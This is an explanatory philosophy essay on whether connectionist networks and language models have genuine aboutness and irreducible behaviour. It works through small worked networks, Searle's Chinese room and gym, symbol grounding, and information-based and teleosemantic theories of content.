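# Whether connectionist neural networks have genuine intentionality and irreducible behaviour

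## What is being asked, and a small network to ask it about

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and its abilities come from adjusting the weights. Researchers first built these systems as simplified models of the brain. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are networks of the same general kind.

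Two philosophical claims about connectionist networks recur. One is that a network's inner states are about things in their own right, and not only because people interpret them that way. The other is that a network's behaviour is irreducible, meaning that taking the network apart will never fully explain it. Neither claim is easy to judge as stated, because "about" and "irreducible" each cover several ideas. It helps to consider a network small enough to check by hand.

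### Units, weights and activation patterns

A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. *Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, turns this into 0.70. A cruder function is the threshold, with which the unit fires (outputs 1) if the total exceeds a set value and outputs 0 otherwise.

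Input units hold the values that come from outside the network, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie between them. The list of values that the hidden units take for a given input is called an activation pattern. With two hidden units, the pattern is a point on a plane, and with a thousand, a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Since all the units perform much the same sum, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out.

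### The exactly-one network

The "exclusive or" function takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single threshold unit can compute it, a limit that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969. A unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t fires when w1x1 + w2x2 is greater than t. To compute exclusive or, it must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w1 and w2 are each greater than t. But then w1 + w2 is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, where the output should be 0.

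Two hidden units remove the difficulty:

- h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5.
- h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.
- The output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So h1 fires when at least one input is on, h2 fires when both are, and the output fires when h1 does and h2 does not. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden pattern, (1, 0), so nothing after the hidden layer distinguishes them. Jurafsky and Martin find the same merger in a version with a different fixed function, and describe the hidden layer as forming a representation of the input. Engineers use the word freely in this sense. Much of the dispute is about whether this usage has any philosophical significance.

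Networks wired differently can produce the same table. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) includes a network with a single hidden unit, whose threshold is 1.5. The inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit connects to it with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell this network from the one in the table, although this one has no unit that fires when at least one input is on.

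Each hidden unit in the two-hidden-unit network has a natural interpretation of its own, but only the pattern across both stands for "exactly one". This is called distributed representation, and it is usual in larger networks. The standard early example is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into a phonetic code for a speech synthesiser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysis of the network showed that vowels produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units and consonants produced another, with no single unit standing for either.

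### Training by error correction

The thresholds above were easy to set by hand, but in any network of useful size a training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random weights. For each example, it presents an input, compares the output with a target, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It often repeats these steps hundreds of thousands of times.

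Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to do this when there are hidden units. The change to a weight is the product of a small constant (the learning rate), the activation of the sending unit, and an error signal for the receiving unit. For a sigmoid output unit with activation o and target t, the error signal is (t − o) × o × (1 − o). Suppose the target for Jurafsky and Martin's unit had been 1. Its output was 0.70, so the error signal is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.06. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on the input of 0.6 rises from 0.3 to about 0.34.

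A hidden unit has no target, so the procedure computes its error signal from the error signals of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those signals by the connecting weight, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by h × (1 − h), where h is the hidden unit's activation. The method is called backpropagation because errors pass backward through the network. It needs activation functions with a usable slope, which a hard threshold lacks, so a trained version of the exactly-one network would have smooth units instead of the threshold units in the table.

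Both sides of the argument about meaning can cite this procedure. People choose the examples and the targets, so the output reflects human purposes, but nobody chooses what the hidden units come to respond to.

### From small networks to language models

A language model consists of the same elements in far greater numbers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Many layers then transform these lists by weighted sums and fixed functions. One kind of step, called attention, mixes the lists from different positions in the text, in proportions that the network computes from the lists themselves. The last layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the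 network again on the longer text. A paragraph of output takes perhaps a hundred or more runs. In the main phase of training, the target is the token that came next in a very large body of text, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's judgements of its answers.

### Aboutness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality, or aboutness, as the capacity of a mind or mental state to represent an object, a property or a situation. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A state's content is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality.

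Aboutness is an odd relation because it can hold even when its object does not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. An account of what a network's state is about therefore has to allow for states whose objects do not exist.

Despite the similar spelling, intentionality has no special tie to intending. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) treats intentions as one example among many: an intention to finish an article is about a future action, just as a belief about the weather is about the weather. Asking whether a network has intentionality is therefore different from asking whether it plans or wants anything.

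Intentionality is also different from consciousness. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the amount of petrol in the tank, but nobody supposes that the gauge feels anything. The needle's aboutness depends on the people who build and read gauges, so a philosopher could still hold that the aboutness of beliefs requires consciousness, but that would need a separate argument. It is less clear whether there can be consciousness without intentionality. A throbbing pain certainly feels like something, and many philosophers have denied that it is about anything. Speaks answers that people feel pains in a particular place, so a pain may well be about that part of the body.

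The distinction between original and derived intentionality captures this dependence on makers and readers. A state has derived intentionality if it is about something only because people use or interpret it, as a printed word is. It has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone interpreting it. Speaks defines original intentionality more abstractly, as the kind that one cannot explain in terms of other intentional phenomena. The two definitions differ on a state that gets its content from other states of the same system. Such a state is derived on Speaks's definition, even though it needs no outside interpreter.

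Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a drinks machine that goes into a certain physical state, Q, whenever it accepts a US quarter. Panama once issued a coin, the quarter-balboa, that also put such machines into state Q, because American mints struck it from the same stock as the quarter. In the United States, a machine that goes into state Q on receiving a quarter-balboa has made a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing has changed except the owners' purposes.

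The exactly-one network looks much the same. If its inputs are connected to the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase and its output to a lamp, it is a lighting circuit. If its inputs are the votes of two referees, an output of 1 means that they disagree. The thresholds don't favour either reading. John Searle argued in 1980 that no computer has original intentionality merely by running a program. On that view, as Moisl explains in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, the machine's states are about something only because observers interpret them that way. Dennett and Haugeland lean towards denying that human mental states have original intentionality either, which they call the most promising approach.

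### Four things "irreducible" can mean

People often call a network irreducible because it does something that none of its parts can do, but this is too common and too easy to explain to count as irreducibility. Stephan (2004), in *Phenomenal Emergence*, calls a property systemic if a system has it and none of the system's parts does. His examples are a frog's jumping and a connectionist network's ability to recognise patterns. The exactly-one network has a systemic property too, since no single threshold unit can compute its function, yet that property can be derived from its three thresholds in four lines, as in the table above. A serious claim of irreducibility has to mean something stronger, and there are at least four candidates.

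In this sense, the property is **not derivable from the parts**, even in principle. Stephan distinguishes two ways the derivation might fail. The property may not follow from how the parts behave inside the whole (the vertical condition), or that behaviour may not follow from how the parts behave alone or in other wholes (the horizontal condition).

Some behaviour follows entirely from a system's parts but is **not knowable without running the system**. An example is the sequence produced by starting with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with μ × x × (1 − x). With μ = 2 the value settles at 0.5, which a line of algebra shows without any iteration. Above a μ of about 3.58 the sequence becomes chaotic, and very slightly different starting values soon lead to quite different sequences. The practical way to find the hundredth value is then to compute the ninety-nine before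 it. Stephan uses this function as his example and stresses that such unpredictability is entirely compatible with reducibility.

"Irreducible" can mean **not divisible into parts with separate jobs**, which is a claim about how a system is organised. The exactly-one network can be divided this way. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output combines them. NETtalk is harder to divide because its pattern for vowels extends over all the hidden units, and no single unit has the job of detecting vowels. Every detail of its behaviour might still follow from its weights.

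Someone could accept a complete account of a network's units and weights and still hold that this mechanical vocabulary cannot replace talk of beliefs and goals, because it leaves out what such talk conveys. Brentano held a strong form of this view, that intentionality is an irreducible feature of the mental.

The exactly-one network is not irreducible in any of these senses. We can predict its output without running it, since x1 + x2 falls between 0.5 and 1.5 only when exactly one input is on, and we can explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. A large network may well be irreducible in some senses but not others, so a claim that it is "irreducible" is incomplete until the claimant specifies the sense.

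### Why the two claims are independent

A storm may not divide into parts with separate functions, and forecasters have to simulate it to learn where it will go, but it is not about anything. Conversely, the drinks machine's engineers can understand it completely, including which slugs it will accept, but if state Q lacks original intentionality, that is not because they understand the machine. Among the accounts of content that Speaks lists, one makes representation depend on whether a state varied together with some condition while the system was learning, and another on whether the state has the biological function of being present when the condition holds. Neither requires the mechanism to be hard to understand. A device with a published wiring diagram could meet the learning condition, and on that account it would represent.

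So we can't treat a network's opacity as evidence that its states are about something, or a successful circuit diagram as evidence that they aren't. The two claims are connected only in the sense of irreducibility that concerns vocabulary. If Brentano was right, anything with original intentionality is irreducible in that sense. According to Speaks, most recent theorists think he was wrong and try to explain original intentionality through causes, laws or functions.

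Anyone assessing a claim about a network's intentionality or irreducibility should first ask which state or behaviour it concerns, because a network can have millions of inner states and they may not all need the same verdict. If the claim is that a state is about something, the next question is whether the state would keep its content if every user stopped interpreting it. If it might, we need to know which facts about the network's history or workings fix that content, and whether the contents belong to separate states that could count as individual beliefs. If the claim is that a behaviour is irreducible, the first question is whether the behaviour can be derived from the network's parts, since a failure there would undercut any explanation by parts. The next questions are whether the behaviour can be predicted without running the network and whether the network's work divides into separate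 jobs, which both depend on what researchers have found in actual models. The last question should be whether a mechanical vocabulary could replace talk of beliefs and goals, because the answer depends on what the network's states turned out to be about and how much the mechanical account explained.

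## Whether the meaning belongs to the network or to its users

A simple test of original intentionality is to ask what a system's states would be about if nobody were left to label its inputs and outputs. The exactly-one network does badly on this test, since nothing in its wiring makes its inputs represent stair switches rather than referees' votes. By contrast, a hermit's belief that it is raining seems to be about rain whether or not anyone else knows he holds it.

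Even the function that the small network computes depends partly on how people label its voltages. Suppose it is a circuit in which a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If an engineer reads the voltages the other way round, the output is 1 whenever the inputs match, so the circuit computes "both or neither". Searle came to hold that what any computer computes depends on interpretation in this way. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, he thought that mindless machines run programs only because people can interpret their physical operations that way. But the voltages follow the same causal pattern however people label them, and would do so without any users. The question is whether that pattern could be enough to make the network's states about something.

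### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) claimed that running a program is never enough for intentionality. He supported this by describing a person who runs the program and still lacks the relevant intentionality.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching them with other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules and hands others back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions, and those going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He can give a sensible reply about his favourite colour without knowing that the exchange was about colours.

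Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, turned the story into an argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols without reference to meaning, and the symbols can stand for anything the user likes.
2. Human minds have contents, so thoughts can be about things.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to meaning nor guarantees it. The story of the room is there to support this premise.

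Searle concluded that no program is enough for a mind. He was arguing against the claim that anything running the right program must have a mind, even if it is made of beer cans. He said he had not shown that computers cannot think, and he left open whether something other than a brain could. He then added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and inferred that any other system with a mind would need causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. Since he also thought that science knew very little about how brains cause minds, his argument gives us no way to check whether a particular machine has those powers.

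The systems reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese, and the man is like a single neuron in it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head now contains a second system, which understands Chinese although the English speaker doesn't. That is coherent, but we would have no reason to believe it without an account of understanding.

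Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the whole debate and instead examines the Chinese room's rule book. The book is finite, but a Chinese speaker could ask for infinitely many sums, so it can't be a list of answers and must contain a method for doing arithmetic. This corrects the common picture of a man looking up stock replies, but it doesn't establish whether the symbols in the book are about anything.

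Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but objected that he was not entitled to his third premise, which already contained most of the conclusion. They illustrated this with a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In this argument, electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it, so electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. The supporting example is a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell he is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch black. Maxwell was still right, and the room is dark because the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, to produce visible waves.

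The luminous room shows that being unable to imagine how one thing could produce another is poor evidence that it can't. Searle's account of symbols suggests a reply to this. A moving magnet has physical effects, but 0s and 1s considered purely as symbols have none, so there is nothing for further research to discover. That seems right about a program in the abstract, but a running network is a physical object with causes and effects, and it may be connected to other things in the world. Even if we grant Searle's third premise, some of those connections could give its states content.

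### The Chinese gym

Searle's Chinese room resembles older, symbolic AI programs, in which explicit rules rearrange symbols that each stand for something. A connectionist network has no such rules, and the activation of a single unit often stands for nothing in particular. One might therefore think that Searle's argument applies only to symbolic programs.

Searle's answer was the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. A gym for the exactly-one network would need three people. Two watch a pair of lamps. The first raises a hand if at least one lamp is lit, and the second raises a hand if both are. The third rings a bell when only the first person's hand is up. None of them needs to know what the lamps are for. Searle thought the same would be true of a gym big enough to answer questions in Chinese, and that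 neither the people nor the gym as a whole could learn what any Chinese word meant.

Searle also pointed out that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything a parallel machine can. The man alone in his room could therefore compute anything the entire gym could. The Churchlands suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of its members had, just as brains have features that neurons lack. Searle accepted that this was possible but said computation would not be the reason.

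Searle seems to be right on that narrow point. A person can calculate weighted sums by hand, or follow rules for symbols, without knowing what the sums or symbols mean. If form is not enough for meaning in a symbolic program, it is hard to see why it would be enough in a network. But the argument takes no account of learning. The origin of the rule book doesn't matter in Searle's story, whereas a trained network's weights result from the examples it received. If a state's content depends on how the state came about, two systems that compute the same function could differ in what their states are about.

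### Whose meanings training puts in

A San Diego State University thesis on the intentionality of the programmer argues that designers project their own meanings onto a network when they label its nodes or train it towards targets they have chosen. NETtalk is a likely example, since its outputs stand for speech sounds in a code that people supplied. The thesis allows that self-organising networks, which learn without targets, may avoid this problem.

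The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s, makes a good test. Each unit has a list of weights, one for each number in the input. When an input arrives, the unit with the closest weights wins, and its weights move towards the input. Its neighbours on the map also move, but less. In a very small version, which ignores neighbours, each input is a single number and there are two units, with weights of 4 and 6. The winner moves half the distance to the input:

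| Input | Winner | Its weight moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit A | from 4 to 2.5 |
| 9 | Unit B | from 6 to 7.5 |
| 2 | Unit A | from 2.5 to 2.25 |
| 10 | Unit B | from 7.5 to 8.75 |

Unit A now responds to low numbers and unit B to high ones. The designer chose to have two units but did not specify that 1 belongs with 2 and 9 with 10, so the grouping is not just a projection of the designer's labels. But the grouping does not determine what the groups are about. If the numbers come from a thermometer, the map sorts cold from hot, and if they come from a price list, it sorts cheap from expensive. So self-organisation removes one source of borrowed meaning but leaves the ambiguity we found in the exactly-one network. A permanently attached thermometer would strengthen the case that the groups are about cold and hot, but because of the attachment, not because the map had learned without a teacher.

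Language models are harder to classify. Nobody has to label their training text, but each word they learn to predict is one that a person wrote, usually to say something. Any meaning that a model borrows in the main phase of training comes mostly from a huge number of writers and very little from the programmer. Developers' purposes shape the later training on people's judgements more directly. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that this later training mainly controls the output and does not significantly alter the model's internal representation, but notes that others disagree.

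The worry about programmers raised in the thesis therefore doesn't apply to most of what a language model learns. A better question is whether a network that learns from words people used meaningfully can inherit the meaning of those words.

### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how purely symbolic systems could acquire meaning that does not depend on outside interpretation. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary, where each definition would lead only to more Chinese words. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to things through the senses and building the other symbols out of them. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.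 Harnad thought connectionist networks were a natural candidate for the mechanism that learns to recognise the things basic symbols refer to.

Searle had already considered putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms. He replied that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of which happened to come from a camera, and send out others that moved an arm. This again assumes that the symbols have meaning only if the man understands them. If a state's content comes from its causal connections to the world, we have no reason to expect the man to notice it.

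Keshet argues that models trained only on text work in a closed domain, where tokens are defined only by their relations to other tokens. Many current models also take in images or sound, but Keshet replies that text still tends to dominate in these models, which underuse the other inputs and often hallucinate as a result. This is evidence that the models use their inputs badly, but weaker evidence that their states are not about what the inputs show, since a person with poor eyesight can also misdescribe a scene they really see.

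Choi objects that grounding leaves no trace in writing, since someone who saw a dog bark and someone who only read about it can write exactly the same sentence. That is true, so we can't tell from a sentence alone whether its writer is grounded. But grounding may still affect what the writer's inner states are about.

### If nothing has original intentionality

According to Daniel Dennett, even people lack the intrinsic content that Searle requires, meaning content that owes nothing to any outside purpose. In a story from 1987, Dennett imagines someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry his hibernating body. For hundreds of years the robot will have to find energy and avoid dangers that its builder can't foresee, so it must be able to form its own plans. By Searle's standard, its states have only derived content, because it exists to serve its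 builder's purposes. But Dennett argued that natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes, so if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

One reply to Dennett's argument is that natural selection has no purposes and doesn't interpret anything, so the content it produces doesn't come from an interpreter. That content would still be original if "original" means only that nobody has to interpret it. Dennett's argument is stronger against the idea that being designed by something else prevents a system from having original intentionality.

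If Dennett is right, asking whether a system's states would still have meaning without users does not distinguish people from machines. The test then becomes how much a system's own workings and surroundings limit what an interpreter could sensibly take its states to be about, which is a matter of degree. The limits are slight for the drinks machine, since moving it to Panama is enough to turn a correct response into a mistake, but they would be much tighter for a robot that had looked after itself for centuries.

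### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural. They extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely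 many possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using. The intention need not be a conscious thought. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and that one of them explains why she said "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think language models lack even these modest intentions. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful parts of language. The word "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever sort of bat it refers to. And since training aims only at prediction, a model could at most intend to predict tokens. On their view, readers supply the meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form an English sentence. They call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge by attributing it.

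The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that first replaces a token, because later layers combine this vector with information from the surrounding words. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". A model may therefore have different inner states for the two sorts of bat. These states aren't necessarily concepts of animals and equipment, since they might only record which words tend to occur together. But the training objective doesn't settle whether they are concepts, just as the fact that natural selection favours reproduction doesn't stop people from thinking about other things.

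Some philosophers doubt that the producer's intentions matter so much. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that words can get their reference from a linguistic community. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false, because Gödel proved it. But she is still talking about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she acquired the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model learns from text by the same community, so perhaps its use of "Peano" refers to Peano too.

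Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would have to be very slight, something like a general intention to be part of the linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't. The aardvark example shows that a contrary intention can break the link to the community's use, but it doesn't show that the link needs a positive intention.

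Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose, without appealing to intentions, that a system's term can denote the dominant causal source of the associated information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. Like the objection about "bat", this one considers only the initial vector. A more serious difficulty is that most effects do not represent their causes. A foot is the dominant cause of a footprint, but the footprint doesn't refer to the foot. Cappelen and Dever's proposal needs a theory of content to explain why some effects represent their causes when most don't.

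A photocopier has no intentions, yet a photocopied book still has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) suggest that a language model's outputs could carry derived meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy keeps its meaning because the copier preserves the original text, whereas a model responds only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English.

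This is like shipping the drinks machine to Panama, and it suggests that the network alone doesn't determine what its words mean. But it doesn't follow that the present users do. The training texts have different histories in the two communities, and Mandelkern and Linzen could say that this explains the difference in meaning. It is also doubtful that such a community could exist, because what people write about bats depends partly on what bats do. It would be difficult to change the meanings wildly without changing the statistics.

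Philosophers still disagree about how much of this meaning could belong to the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) attributes meaning and accountability entirely to humans. On its account, this follows from what it takes to participate in a language game, a shared practice in which words have their use, so no improvement in the technology would change it.

Keshet grants language models only derived aboutness. He says that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, and he thinks language models are like the thermometer. However, he requires intrinsic intentionality to be meaningful for the subject as well as independent of outside interpretation. That may be the right requirement for moral responsibility, his main topic. But a state could be about something without an interpreter and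 still mean nothing to the system that has it, so his argument doesn't rule out this weaker kind of original intentionality.

Choi rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. For him, a system has intentionality over a domain if it contains a fixed, finite mechanism that generates correct and independent outputs in that domain. He scores a system by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the length of the system's description. The exactly-one network is an XOR gate. Choi gives such a gate two outputs and about 4 bits of description, so it scores log₂ 2 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and this score stays the same because the gate's domain is fixed. A method for multiplication handles longer and longer numbers without a longer description, so its score grows without limit, which is Choi's condition for knowing a domain. He thinks current language models also have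 a suitable mechanism, and he applies the same standard to brains.

Choi presents this as a competing framework, not as a refutation of Searle on his own terms. Its weak point on this question is its use of "correct", because Choi accepts that outputs are correct only relative to a domain and that meaning requires a domain as well as a mechanism. If someone has to say whether the domain is stair switches or referees' votes, an interpreter is involved again.

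### Words and inner states

The meaning of a model's words is separate from the content of its inner states. A photocopied page can be full of meaningful sentences even though nothing inside the copier is about their subject. Conversely, an ant's trail in the sand may mean nothing in English even though states in the ant's brain are about food.

Showing that a language model's words have meaning would not settle whether its inner states do. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory of linguistic intentionality to language models. On that theory, a word is about something if it performs its function by mapping onto some state of the world. Grindrod argues that language models use such a mapping when they produce words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that, even if he is right, this doesn't show that a model performs the mapping intentionally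 or has any mental properties.

If meaningful words require communicative intentions and language models have none, then their outputs are meaningless, but their inner states could still be about things in the world, such as bats. An animal can represent its surroundings without intending to tell anyone about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that language models store information about objects in the world, which is a claim about inner states. To assess it, we need to know what causes those states, how the network uses them, and what would make one of them wrong.

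## What would make a network's inner state be about something

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals, and one of its hidden units fires for 95 of 100 dogs, 20 of 50 wolves and nothing else. If firing means "dog", the 20 firings for wolves are errors. If it means "dog or wolf", every firing is correct, and if it means nothing, no firing is either correct or incorrect.

Philosophers test whether a state has content by asking whether it could be wrong. A belief that it is raining passes because it could be false. Smoke fails because when a smoke machine makes an audience think there is a fire, only the audience is mistaken. A state that could not be wrong is merely an effect of something else. A theory that gives the unit a content therefore has to explain which firings would be errors, and why. The main theories appeal to information, function, structural resemblance or role in inference.

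### Information

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske based an account of content on the information that one event carries about another. On his strict definition, a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if the probability of its being a dog, given the signal, is 1. The unit fires 115 times, 95 of them for dogs, so when it fires, the probability that the animal is a dog is 95/115, or about 0.83, and the firing does not carry the information that the animal is a dog. It does carry the information that the animal is a dog or a wolf, because the unit fires only for dogs and wolves.

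If its content is fixed this way, the unit can never misrepresent anything, because whatever sets it off becomes part of what it means. If it had also fired for three foxes, it would have meant "dog, wolf or fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

One response is to relax the standard. If a probability of 0.8 is enough, the unit means "dog" and its firing for wolves is an error. But the figure of 0.83 depends on how many dogs and wolves there are. If there were 100 wolves instead of 50, and the unit still fired for two in five of them, the probability would drop to 95/135, or 0.70. The unit would then no longer mean "dog", although nothing inside the network had changed.

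Dretske's remedy was to let only the learning period fix the content. A network that was trained on dogs and cats, and was first shown a wolf afterwards, could then mistake the wolf for a dog. Jerry Fodor objected that the unit would also have fired for a wolf during training, had there been one, so it had indicated "dog or wolf" all along. The remedy doesn't help if the 50 wolves were in the training set.

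Fodor suggested looking at which connection depends on the other. Perhaps wolves activate the unit only because dogs do, while dogs would activate it even if wolves didn't. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, agrees that the outputs of a trained network may well show this dependence. But the dependence exists because a person trained the output to go with one property, so Fodor's condition describes the difference between content and error without explaining it.

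Almost any hidden unit in a network trained to classify photographs of animals carries information about the pixels and the light that reached the camera, as well as about the animal. Smoke also carries information about fire without representing it, so a state needs something more than correlation to have content.

### Function

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed from 1984, what a state is about also depends on its history, specifically on what earlier states of its kind did that caused the kind to persist. The function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A failing heart still has that function. In the same way, a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because catching flies explains why frogs have the mechanism that triggers the tongue.

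For a network, the obvious place to look for what a hidden unit means is its training. Suppose the targets are 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and that at some stage the output is 0.7 for both a certain dog and a certain wolf. By the formula for sigmoid output units, the error signal is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.06, for the dog and −0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about −0.15, for the wolf. If the hidden unit is equally active for both animals, training on the dog strengthens the unit's connection to the output, and training on the wolf weakens it by more than twice as much. The unit's response to dogs therefore helps explain why the connection is there, and its responses to the 20 wolves are mistakes that training has not removed. Whether the five missed dogs are also mistakes depends on whether the unit's inactivity means "no dog" or means nothing. If the targets had been 1 for wolves as well,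 a unit with the same pattern of responses would mean "dog or wolf".

This procedure, a form of gradient descent, can probably give a unit a function in Millikan's sense, which requires only that a thing's effects explain why it is there. Each adjustment to a weight depends quite directly on how that weight affected the error. The case is less obvious than that of natural selection, which works on a population in which some variants leave more copies than others. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of weights, and it calculates each change instead of trying out rivals. Not every weight qualifies, because some stay close to their random starting values. A unit may also respond to things that never made any difference to the error, so we have to establish a unit's function case by case.

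Another worry is that the functions belong to the people who set the targets. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* argues that a language model's function is to do what its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to a query, and concludes that its reference is derivative. But arranging the selection doesn't show that the result is derivative. Breeders decide which sheepdogs have puppies, yet nobody thinks that a sheepdog's perception is about sheep only because a breeder interprets it that way. After training, it is a historical fact that certain effects shaped the weights, regardless of what anyone now thinks the unit is for.

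The main objection to the theory is that it makes content depend too much on history. If someone typed in random weights that happened to match the trained ones exactly, the new network would behave identically, but on this theory its states would be about nothing. Many people find that hard to accept. Shea defends a role for history by arguing that some of our reasons for attributing content, such as explaining how a system came to succeed, already involve the system's past.

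### When training rewards a background cue

Now suppose that 95 of the 100 dogs and 20 of the 50 wolves were standing on grass, and that no other photograph in the set contained any. A unit that responded only to grass would have exactly the same record as before. New photographs, in which the animal and the background vary separately, would expose the difference:

| New photograph | Unit | If firing means "dog" | If firing means "grass" |
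|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Fires | Correct | Correct |
| Dog on sand | Silent | Misses the dog | Nothing to detect |
| Wolf on grass | Fires | Wrong | Correct |
| Empty lawn | Fires | Wrong | Correct |

Shea retells a well-known story of this kind, about a network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well until the researchers tried it on new photographs. The tank pictures in the original set had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light. As far as Shea knew, the researchers never published the case, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

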